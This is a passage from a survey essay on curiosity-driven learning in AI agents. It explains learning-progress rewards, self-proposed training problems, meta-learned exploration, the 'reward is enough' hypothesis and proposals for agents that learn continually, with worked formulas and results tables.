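Several of the same researchers worked on the estimation problem in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025). Their agent is a language model that practises goals in a similar text world. With thousands of possible goals, it can't attempt each one often enough to notice whether it is improving. It therefore trains a predictor to estimate, from the wording of a goal $g$, the probability $C_t(g)$ that it would succeed. An older copy of the predictor gives the estimate from $N$ steps earlier, and the difference is the learning progress:

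$$LP_t(g)=\lvert C_t(g)-C_{t-N}(g)\rvert$$

Suppose the estimate for growing a carrot has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, and the estimate for picking up water from 0.95 to 0.96. Learning progress is then 0.3 for the carrot and 0.01 for the water, so an agent that picks goals in proportion to progress will practise growing the carrot thirty times as often. An impossible goal stays at 0 and gets almost no practice.

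The predictor uses the meanings of words, so evidence about carrots also changes its estimate for beets. In WorldLLM, people had to do that kind of grouping by hand. Among the methods that Gaven and colleagues compared, only MAGELLAN let the agent master every goal in a large set that changed during training. This is good evidence that a pretrained model's knowledge can make a learning-progress reward practical, although people still wrote the goals.

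### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained model to judge which things are worth learning about. An agent first explores and records images. GPT-4 compares these images in pairs and picks the more interesting one from each. A small network then trains on those choices to give any image an interest score.

The agent explores again, this time training a world model as it goes. Its reward is the interest score plus a measure of how much several networks disagree about what will happen next. Their predictions differ where the agent has little experience and agree where it has plenty. If the outcome is pure noise, all the networks eventually predict the average, so the disagreement fades and the agent moves on. Disagreement can thus stand in for information gain, and it takes less computation. The agent first heads for situations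 with a high interest score, and once it gets there, disagreement counts for more.

In one test, the agent controlled a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks and a drawer. It interacted with the objects more than an agent that sought only disagreement did. The world model trained during this exploration also helped agents learn new tasks faster. Because that model is a neural network, its weights store what the agent learns, whereas WorldLLM keeps what it learns in written hypotheses.

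*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) uses real scientific data instead of games. A language model receives a dataset and no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, for example that two variables rise together, and the system asks it many times whether the hypothesis is true. The share of yes answers measures its belief. The system then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, shows the model the result, and asks again. The reward is Bayesian surprise, the divergence between the model's beliefs before and after it sees the result.

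In a simplified version with a single probability, a belief that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 earns

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.65\text{ bits}$$

whereas a belief that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 earns about 0.05 bits. The system uses these rewards to search a tree of hypotheses, where each new hypothesis builds on an earlier one. It spends more of its budget on branches that have produced surprises.

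Across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than other search methods did with the same budget. AutoDiscovery was designed to find such results, so the comparison favours it. Human experts' judgments matter more, and they also found about two-thirds of the discoveries surprising. A result can surprise an expert without being important, but surprising experts is a much harder test than beating a random player at Atari.

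AutoDiscovery doesn't update the model. As Amayuelas and colleagues point out, the results stay in the search tree. In a new search on the same data, the same findings could count as just as surprising.

### Problems that a model sets for itself

WorldLLM, SENSEI and AutoDiscovery all put a curiosity reward into a specially built agent. Other systems stay closer to ordinary post-training, which rewards a language model for correct answers to problems. In these systems, the model also writes the problems and gets a reward when they are suitably difficult.

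In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The solver then has to work out whichever of the program, the input or the output the system has hidden. Python checks the answer. If the solver succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

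$$r=\begin{cases}1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1\\ 0 & \text{if } p=0\text{ or }p=1\end{cases}$$

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. It has no program to check the answers, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. Here $p$ is the fraction of attempts that agree with that answer, and the Challenger earns

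$$r=1-2\,\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble each other.

| $p$ | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Challenger's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give no reward for a problem that the solver always gets right, because this kind of training compares a model's attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt earns the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. But Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost always fails, while R-Zero gives it to problems on which half of the solver's answers match its most common answer.

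Both systems improved their models without any problems written by people. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average on standard coding and maths tests by 10.2 points, and larger models gained more. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-weight model's scores by about 6.5 points in maths and 7.5 in general reasoning.

However, R-Zero's answers got less reliable as its questions got harder. In the first round of training, about 79% of the answers it treated as correct were correct. By the third round this had fallen to 63%, so the Solver was learning from more mistakes. With more rounds of training, the gains eventually reversed. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because it checks answers by running programs in Python, but few subjects have such a reliable checker. A model that sets itself problems in history or biology would have to rely on its own judgment or on experiments.

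A good checker would not fix everything, because success rate measures how hard a problem is, not whether practice helps. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of ten outputs it will produce. The solver guesses right about a tenth of the time, and the proposer gets a reward of about 0.9 for a problem the solver can't learn from. In R-Zero, an ambiguous question with two equally plausible readings could split the answers evenly and get the maximum reward. This is the noisy TV problem again, except that the agent now creates the source of noise itself.

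### Paying the teacher for the student's improvement

The obvious remedy is to measure the learning. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a method in which one copy of a model teaches another. The teacher writes practice problems and the student trains on them. The experimenters then test the student on a small set of hard maths problems and reward the teacher according to how much the student has improved.

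The original model had failed each of the hard problems in all 128 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. The teacher's problems gave the student enough intermediate steps to start making progress. Rewarding measured improvement also worked better than rewarding suitable difficulty, and it avoided the instability and loss of variety that often affect rewards that take less computation. Clear, well-formed practice problems mattered more than correct answers from the teacher.

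SOAR supports the optimistic view in one respect: a pretrained model can identify what would be useful to study next, even for problems it can't solve. But each reward requires a round of student training, which takes much more compute than counting correct answers. The teacher is also rewarded only when the student's learning helps with a set of hard problems that people chose and that have known answers.

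### What curiosity adds in small networks

It is hard to tell how much curiosity contributes in these systems, because so much of their ability comes from pretraining. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026), in *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, trained small networks from scratch. Their simulated robot has two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a very low-resolution camera. It receives commands such as "push left" followed by a colour and a shape. The robots trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands and were tested regularly on the other 120.

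The robot earns a reward for carrying out the command and another for moving unpredictably. Curious robots also earn

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z_t\mid o_t,h_{t-1})\,\big\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_{t-1})\,\big]$$

where $z_t$ is the robot's internal description of what is going on, $p$ is its belief about this before the latest observation $o_t$, $q$ is its belief afterwards, and $h_{t-1}$ summarises what came before. This resembles information gain, but the belief is about the present situation and not about the fixed rules of the environment. The robot's world model trains to make this quantity small while the robot's policy trains to make it large, so the policy keeps looking for new situations as the model catches up.

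After 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, against 41% for robots without the curiosity reward. But the robots without the reward reached 80.8% when they trained for 120,000 rounds. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) conclude in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, the preprint of the same study, that curiosity speeds up learning but is not strictly necessary for it. Vocabulary size also mattered, as curious robots with only 48 possible commands carried out only 29% of the unpractised ones.

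Halfway through training, the robots often did things unrelated to the command. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a statement from OIST, the Okinawa institute where the researchers work, reports that the robots knocked objects over although no task required it. An objective that makes a system seek to learn should produce this kind of behaviour, and here it came from a standard neural network with an extra term in its reward.

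But part of what looks like the robots' own interest came from the experimenters, who decided when a second voice would speak. Whenever a robot achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one, this voice named what it had done. The most successful robots were also curious about the voice, and robots that were curious only about sight, touch and their own joints did less well. A robot that wants to hear something unexpected from the voice has to achieve one of the goals on the experimenters' list.

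Francesco Poli and colleagues at Cambridge studied how curiosity affects the learner (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2026, *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*). They tested how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explore, then built similar mechanisms into artificial networks. The networks chose what to practise from 20 cognitive tasks, under physical constraints like a brain's. They developed structures resembling an adult brain's and could combine skills in new ways. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity results from the brain's complexity and also helps to create it.

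Bownds cautions that reproducing some summary features of brains does not show that infants' brains develop by the same algorithm. The finding that a trainable network can direct its own practice and develop useful general abilities is more relevant to the dispute about AI. This result can't be attributed to curiosity alone, because the physical constraints also contributed.

### Who chooses the questions

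The main objection to the optimistic view is that people still make the most important choices. Amayuelas and colleagues say WorldLLM meets the first four of their commitments but not the fifth, which requires an agent to decide for itself what to investigate. People specified WorldLLM's space of hypotheses, and its prompt lists the plants and animals and includes the fact that releasing one object on another can transform it. What counts as interesting was fixed before SENSEI began exploring. AutoDiscovery comes closest because it chooses its own questions, but people choose the datasets.

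Defenders of the view can reply that every learner works inside a frame it didn't choose. Evolution gave infants an interest in faces and moving objects, and most scientists work on data and problems they inherited from others. Task-driven curiosity, as Amayuelas and colleagues define it, allows for such a frame. The frames have also become wider. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent had 100 states to explore, whereas AutoDiscovery can investigate any question that might be answered from a dataset. On this argument, a system with access to the whole internet and a laboratory would have such a wide frame that it would hardly matter who set it.

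The reply is a good answer to the claim that these systems are not curious at all, but a weaker defence of the claim that a new objective is *enough*. In a wider frame there are more trivial things to learn, so more depends on the model's judgement of what matters, and that judgement comes from what people have already written. A model might well give a low interest score to an odd measurement that later turns out to be a discovery. Nobody has yet shown how far a sense of interest learned from people's writing can guide research beyond what those people found interesting.

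Agents also have tasks to finish, so someone has to decide how much a bit of information is worth compared with a finished task. Amayuelas and colleagues treat this as an open problem for agents that act through language and software tools. If the curiosity reward is too small, it won't change what the agent does, and if it is too large, the agent won't finish the user's work.

Rewarding a model for learning during training is also different from producing a system that seeks to learn. Zhao and colleagues judged Absolute Zero by how well the trained model answered other people's questions. The model set itself problems because the training procedure prompted it to and rewarded it for the result. Higher test scores are a benefit, but they don't show whether the model would look for something to learn once the training procedure stops prompting it.

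## The view that ordinary rewards already produce a drive to learn

An agent that will spend a long time in an unfamiliar place has a reason to learn even if nobody rewards it for learning, because what it finds out early can earn it more reward later. On this view, that reason is enough to produce a drive to learn, and developers only need to train agents on tasks an agent can't do well without finding things out.

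### Reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the broadest version of this argument in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to find pebble beaches, work out how tides move the pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually invent machines. It gets no points for understanding tides, but understanding them helps it collect more pebbles.

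The argument about learning starts from an agent's limited capacity. Some knowledge can be innate, as when a newborn gazelle runs from a lion. But an early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, might hunt or farm, and might face locusts or war. The knowledge needed for all these lives would not fit into one agent, so each agent has to learn what its own life requires. An agent depends more on what it learns as its environment becomes richer and longer-lived.

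This shows that a successful agent must learn, but not that it must seek to learn, since it might learn everything it needs incidentally. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee of how quickly an agent would acquire any ability, and they concede that learning will fail in some artificial environments. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. That is a reasonable complaint about intelligence in general, but for exploration there is a precise theory, dating back to the 1950s, of when a reward-seeking agent should look for information.

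### What a look is worth

The simplest case is a choice between two slot machines, which researchers call the arms of a bandit problem. The safe arm pays 0.6 on every pull. The unknown arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds, so one pull reveals which. The agent has $T$ pulls in total.

If the agent tries the unknown arm first, half the time it finds the good kind and earns 1 on all $T$ pulls. The other half of the time it earns nothing on the first pull and goes back to the safe arm for the remaining $T-1$. Its expected total is

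$$\tfrac12\,T+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6\,(T-1)=0.8T-0.3$$

whereas staying with the safe arm earns $0.6T$.

| Pulls left | Try the unknown arm first | Stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6 |
| 100 | 79.7 | 60 |

An agent whose only goal is the payout should explore if it has at least two pulls left, but not if it has only one. Exploring lowers the payout of the first pull by 0.1 on average and raises the payout of every later pull by an average of 0.2. If the pulls go on forever but each counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, exploring raises the expected discounted total whenever $\gamma$ is above one third.

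The look yields one bit of information in every row of the table, so an agent that maximised information gain would treat all the rows alike. Now suppose the unknown arm gives a reward of either 0.5 or 0. A pull still yields one bit, but the agent will go back to the safe arm whatever it finds, so the information is useless to it. The formulas for intrinsic reward could not distinguish useful information from useless information. A reward-maximising agent in a warehouse full of coins would leave the boxes shut unless its reward depended on how the coins land.

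The general theory treats what the agent knows as part of its situation. In an ordinary decision problem, the state is the agent's position in the world. In a Bayes-adaptive problem, it is the position $s_t$ together with the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done. Finding something out then moves the agent to a new state, just as walking does, and the best policy plans through its own future learning. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of information as

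$$V_I(s_t,h_t)=V^*(s_t,h_t)-V^*(s_t,h_0)$$

Here $V^*$ is the reward that the best possible policy can expect from that point on, and $h_0$ is the history before the agent has learned anything. Watching a noisy television adds to $h_t$, but $V_I$ stays at zero if nothing on the screen helps the agent earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value, because the agent can then concentrate on the rest.

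Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can certainly eat. There is a one in ten chance that a neighbouring bush is better, but crawling over to check uses energy. If later meals count for nearly as much as the present one, the caterpillar should check, because it can stay there for life if the bush is better and return to the weed if not. If later meals count for little, it should stay on the weed.

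### Training a network to explore

Nobody can compute the best policy exactly except in very small problems. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to approximate it using meta-learning, which means training a system across many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

Researchers train a network on many different problems, such as bandits whose arms pay out with randomly chosen probabilities. The network gets several episodes with each problem. At every step it receives the current observation, its last action and the resulting reward. Its internal activity carries over from one episode to the next and is reset when the problem changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes with a problem, whereas standard training counts one episode at a time. A network that uses its first episode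 to find out which arm is good gets more reward in the later ones, so training reinforces whatever led it to explore. After training, the weights can stay fixed because the network adapts to a new problem through its changing activity.

On bandits with five arms and ten pulls, the trained network earned 6.7 on average, compared with 5.0 for random pulling and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method proven optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 439 and the Gittins index earned 464. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins choices, and it did as well as the index. So the network could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward.

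Duan and colleagues also tested random decision problems with ten states and five actions, where an agent would have to estimate 140 numbers to know the whole environment. With only ten episodes per problem, the network beat every human-designed method they tested. They think it did so because it stopped exploring sooner, since ten episodes were too few to learn all 140 numbers. With 100 episodes, it did slightly worse than the best of those methods.

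*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a much larger agent that DeepMind trained in the same way. It acts in simulated 3D worlds with hidden rules. For example, bringing two particular objects together may replace them with a third, and combining the wrong pair can make the task impossible. After each attempt the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory. The environment can generate more than $10^{40}$ such tasks.

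On tasks it had never seen, AdA tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, and repeated the solution more efficiently after that. Given more attempts, it improved on over 80% of the test tasks. On 30 tasks written by hand, its scores rose about as fast as those of human players, although the humans complained of lag. One task that people could solve and AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training.

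AdA was trained with an ordinary reward, but an automatic procedure selected its training tasks. The procedure estimated how far the agent fell short of what it could achieve on each task, and favoured tasks where the gap was large. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse. Like the learning-progress rewards of the curiosity tradition, the procedure favours what can be learned, but it guides the training program's choices rather than the agent's.

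### The conditions for exploring without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for this kind of exploration to appear. The same problem has to recur, so that information about it stays useful. The agent needs enough memory to use that information. Training has to credit an action with rewards that arrive in later episodes.

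To test this, they trained a small pretrained language model to estimate the reward of each action in two settings, a bandit with three arms and a grid of slippery ice with holes. They then removed one condition at a time. In the scores below, random actions score 0 and an agent with complete information scores 1.

| | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New problem after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
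| Shortest memory tested | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later episodes | about the same | 0.41 |

Recurrence and memory were necessary. Unexpectedly, the third condition, counting later rewards in training, was not. In the bandit task, the agent kept exploring even when training counted only the immediate reward.

Rentschler and Roberts base their explanation on Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. An agent using it draws a random guess about each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. They conjecture that their model's estimates vary in a similar way when it has seen little evidence, so an uncertain arm sometimes looks like the best one. If they are right, the agent was not exploring in order to learn. In the example with the 0.6 arm, Thompson sampling would choose the unknown arm half the time on the first pull, whether one pull remained or a thousand.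 In the grid, which requires several correct steps in a row, this random variation was a poor substitute for training that counted later rewards.

### Language models that ask first

The same approach works with language models that act through text. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of tasks that require gathering information, such as Twenty Questions, Battleship, murder mysteries and customer service. Their method, Paprika, lets a model with 8 billion weights attempt each task many times, then trains it to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over one that failed or took much longer.

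Training on about 22,500 attempts raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. In one held-out task, the model has 20 pulls to identify the best arm of a bandit. Its success rate on this task rose from 42% to 62% after training only on the other nine groups of tasks. The skill transferred unevenly, and performance on the code-breaking game Mastermind barely improved.

Tajwar and colleagues call their agent curious in the paper's title, but they distinguish its curiosity from intrinsic motivation. They want a model that gathers only the information the task requires. Training discourages unnecessary questions, because each one uses up a turn and makes the attempt less likely to be the preferred one.

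Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-weight model up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts from the same position with that reflection in its context. If $g_n$ is the reward from attempt $n$, training maximises the expected value of

$$g_0+\gamma_{\text{traj}}\,g_1+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,g_2$$

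With $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ at 0, only the first attempt would count. At the usual setting of 0.6, success on the second attempt is worth 60% as much as success on the first, so a failed first attempt can still earn credit by revealing something that helps the second succeed. The reflections are also trained, using the reward from the next attempt.

The table gives success rates in percent for this method, LaMer, and the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

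| | Within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. It also did better on household tasks of a kind it had not trained on, scoring 81% against 58% on tasks that involve cooling an object.

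But the LaMer agent's attempts were also more varied, and variety alone would raise the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Changing what the agent remembers gives better evidence that it learns from its failures. It solved 35% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when its memory held only a record of its moves, and 56% when it held only its reflections. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the agent was presumably learning from its planning mistakes rather than uncovering hidden facts. The Minesweeper result is closer to information-seeking, because even a lost game can show where a mine is.

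### Curiosity as a means

These experiments show that ordinary rewards can produce agents that look for information. Critics object that this curiosity is only instrumental, whereas an agent with terminal curiosity would look for information even if it led to nothing else. Suppose an agent has one pull left and must choose between a safe arm worth 0.6 and an unknown arm with an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that is only instrumentally curious would choose the safe arm. An agent that also valued each bit of information at 0.2 would choose the unknown arm, because the one bit it gained would raise that arm's value to 0.7.

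The drive to learn extends only as far as the period over which training adds up the reward, and the people who design the training choose that period. RL² resets the network's memory whenever the problem changes, so nothing the network learns about one problem can earn it reward in another. Paprika scores each task separately. A company that trains an agent on finished jobs gives it no reason to notice something that would help only with next month's jobs, let alone something that would help another user.

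Research is a particularly hard case for this view. An agent can value a piece of information only if it can foresee, at least roughly, some use for it. When a scientist investigates an odd measurement, the eventual use may depend on theories that nobody has thought of yet. An agent that explored only where it could foresee a benefit would not investigate such measurements, and neither would a network that learned its habits from puzzles whose rewards arrive within 20 turns.

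Amayuelas and colleagues wrote their third commitment, acting to learn, partly to exclude systems whose choices depend entirely on task reward. The boundary is less clear than it sounds, because expected learning also shapes the choices of an ideal reward-maximiser, which with ten pulls left chooses the unknown arm because of what it will learn. When the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues hold only that curiosity has not been demonstrated, which leaves open whether agents like AdA have it.

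Defenders of the view can answer that losing interest in useless facts is a strength, and that a longer future makes more knowledge useful. The pebble collector would end up studying tides, geology and human psychology, and an observer might struggle to tell it from an agent that loved learning. This reply works best for an agent with a single long life, which is what Silver and colleagues have in mind. It works less well for today's language-model agents, which developers mostly train on separate tasks.

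### How a means becomes an end

A more ambitious reply is that animal curiosity arose in the same way. Natural selection favours knowledge only when it helps animals reproduce. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal. They suggest that it explains the brain an infant is born with, and that the infant then develops by learning to maximise an intrinsic reward that ultimately serves reproduction.

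If that is right, terminal curiosity can arise from a process in which information matters only as a means. The pigeons that give up food for information they can't use would be an example, if they really do it for the information. But evolution produced animals with rewards of their own, which keep guiding them in situations their ancestors never met. RL² and its successors train the behaviour directly, without giving the network such rewards, and the behaviour may or may not persist where it earns no reward.

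One plausible reason for evolution to make information rewarding in itself is that animals can't work out what it is worth. The calculation is easy in a two-armed bandit problem but intractable in an environment as complex as a forest. Lidayan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines, pointing out that commonly used reinforcement learning algorithms don't account for the value of information. They interpret rewards for prediction error, novelty or information gain as rough signals of that value. Such a bonus helps when it roughly tracks what the information is worth. Prediction error fails to do this when an agent watches a noisy television, because the static stays unpredictable but teaches the agent nothing useful.

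On this account, the first two views disagree less than they seem to. A perfect reward-maximiser would need no curiosity bonus, but a limited agent may benefit from a crude bonus, and sometimes it needs one that discourages exploration. When Lidayan and colleagues used meta-learning to train an agent on a two-armed bandit with ten pulls, the agent explored too much at first, and a bonus for staying with the first arm that paid out helped it learn faster.

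That bonus had to take a particular form. Paid directly for each pull, it taught the agent to stick with the first winner even when that was the worse arm. Lidayan and colleagues avoid this by choosing a quantity $\phi(h_t)$ that measures how desirable the agent's history is, and paying only for changes in it:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

In the sum of the discounted bonuses, the intermediate $\phi$ terms cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\phi(h_T)-\phi(h_0)$ after $T$ steps. The first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows if $\phi$ is bounded, and the second is the same whatever the agent does. The bonus can therefore speed up training without changing which policy is best. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, $\phi$ was the number of different levers the agent had tried. The bonus made the agent try more levers, but the agent still settled on the rewarding one.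 An agent with a bonus for varied behaviour kept leaving that lever to pull others.

The first agent is clearly the better tool. But it lost interest in levers once it had found the one that gave a reward, because the bonus was designed never to outweigh the task reward. A drive to learn that lasts after the task is solved must sometimes be able to outweigh that reward. An agent with such a drive will then earn less reward, just as the pigeons get less food because of their preference.

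## The view that the train-then-freeze recipe has to go

Engineers decide both how far into the future rewards count during an agent's training and when that training stops. Once it stops, a deployed model has little reason to find out anything it can't use before its task ends. Critics of the train-then-freeze recipe think a drive to learn can't be strong under these conditions.

Critics of the train-then-freeze recipe disagree about what should replace it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik want to automate the decisions that engineers now make about training. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn at every moment of a single long life, and now thinks deep learning's algorithms need reworking too.

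### A controller in place of the engineers

Dupoux and colleagues begin with the example of a toddler with a new toy. The child may try things at random, watch another child play, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and can switch between these ways of learning without help. A language model, by contrast, goes through its kinds of learning in a fixed order set by engineers.

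In the proposed design, System A learns from observation, mostly by predicting parts of its data from other parts, as language models already do. It scales well to huge datasets, but it can't select the data it needs next, and it has trouble telling causes from correlations because it never intervenes. System B learns from action, by trial and error. It can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it may need an enormous number of attempts.

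Each system can help the other. A can give B a compact description of the scene, a world model for planning, and an intrinsic reward such as prediction error. B can get better data for A, either by acting to improve A's predictions, for instance by pointing a camera where those predictions are most uncertain, or by pursuing its own task while A learns from the resulting data. The first approach amounts to a learning-seeking objective of the kind that optimists would add to today's training. Ordinary rewards already produce the second kind of learning.

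System M controls which of these happens at a given moment. It receives a few summary signals and connects or disconnects the other parts in response, without processing images or motor commands itself. This makes it a policy $\pi(a^m\mid s^m)$ over the agent's own learning. Some of its signals concern knowledge, such as confidence, prediction error and learning gain. Others come from built-in detectors for cues such as a face looking at the agent, or from bodily states such as low energy.

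Suppose a household robot keeps failing to open a jar and its predictions aren't improving. M could stop the attempts, turn the camera towards a person opening a similar jar, and send the images to A to learn from. While the robot recharges, M could disconnect the camera and motors and have A and B practise on stored memories.

A and B would still be neural networks of familiar kinds, but M wouldn't learn. Dupoux and colleagues want to hardwire it as a fixed table that determines when the agent explores, plans and acts. They concede that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school, but they argue that a fixed controller can still switch on learning from a teacher. An outer search over simulated lifetimes would choose the table's entries before the agent's life began. The agent would therefore investigate different things throughout its life under the same rules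 for when to investigate.

Nobody has built such a system. Dupoux and colleagues offer a blueprint, but say that "we are probably decades away" from autonomous learners of broad scope. They also worry that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. As safeguards, they suggest audits and a way to intervene in System M. The drive to learn could also go wrong. Animals follow internal signals, such as the pleasure of play, that can lead them away from what those signals evolved to promote, as happens in addiction. An agent in front of a noisy television has a mild version of this problem.

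### One long stream of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object mainly to short episodes, in which a user asks a question, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation. They want agents to have one continuous stream of experience that lasts months or years. A health assistant, for example, might track someone's sleep and activity through a wearable device and adjust its advice based on the results.

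Silver and Sutton would also change where rewards come from. They propose grounded rewards, which are measurements of an action's results, such as the strength of the material an experiment produces. An agent rewarded this way can succeed with an idea that an expert would have dismissed. If an expert instead rates proposed experiments before anyone runs them, the agent can earn rewards only for ideas the expert already appreciates.

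A drive to learn plays only a small part in this plan. Silver and Sutton mention curiosity once, among the exploration techniques of earlier reinforcement learning, and they don't propose a reward for learning. The phrase "intrinsic reward" appears in a footnote about a system that tries to satisfy the user by building its own reward from measurements. For someone who wants to get fitter, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

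The agent would learn because its goals lie far in the future and learning helps it reach them. This setting best suits the argument that reward is enough, because an agent that keeps its memory and runs indefinitely has the most to gain from finding things out early.

Silver and Sutton say today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

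Silver has since become more radical. He left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Fortune, 2026). Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for one of the company's investors, describes what Silver calls a "superlearner". It is meant to discover all its knowledge, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience, with no pretraining.

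Such a system gives up the head start that makes curiosity practical in language models. Like the early Atari agents, it would have to find its first rewards by exploring, so how it explores matters far more than it does for a pretrained model. A large budget speeds up the search but doesn't help the system choose where to look.

### A world too big to learn in advance

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab. As quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas instead of more tweaks. This goes well beyond his essay with Silver and criticizes the methods themselves as well as the train-then-freeze recipe.

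People who hold this view base their case against freezing a model on the big world hypothesis. Javed's version, as summarised by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy even with infinite data.

A hypothetical delivery robot works in a city with a thousand streets but can store a map of only one. It stays on each street for 100 deliveries and needs ten of them to learn the layout. If its engineers freeze it after training, it has a map of only one street, however much data they collected. If it keeps learning, it overwrites the old map each time it moves and delivers well about 90% of the time, without ever converging on a final solution.

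*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as part of its environment, so even a bigger robot would be smaller than the world that contains it. The paper also proposes an objective called interactivity, which measures how well an agent can keep adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. Of the ideas around the big world hypothesis, interactivity comes closest to a reward for learning.

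The reply still has some force in practice. A model with trillions of weights can store a great many streets, and the hypothesis leaves open how often the missing ones matter.

Sutton outlined a design in a talk called *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of the agent learns all the time, and every weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. In a simple linear learner, the update is

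$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $w_i$ its weight, $\delta$ the error and $\alpha_i$ the step size. Sutton published a way to learn the step sizes in 1992. If the latest correction to a weight points the same way as recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly and its step size goes up. If the corrections keep reversing, the weight has been chasing noise and its step size goes down. A weight attached to television static would soon barely move. This protects what the agent has learned from the static, although it doesn't stop the agent from watching.

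The agent also invents its own tasks, in a cycle of five stages. In a kitchen, it might construct a feature such as "the kettle is hot" and set itself the subtask of making that true. It would then learn a routine for doing so, learn a model of what the routine leads to, and plan with the whole routine as a single step. New features build on old ones, so the next subtask could be making tea.

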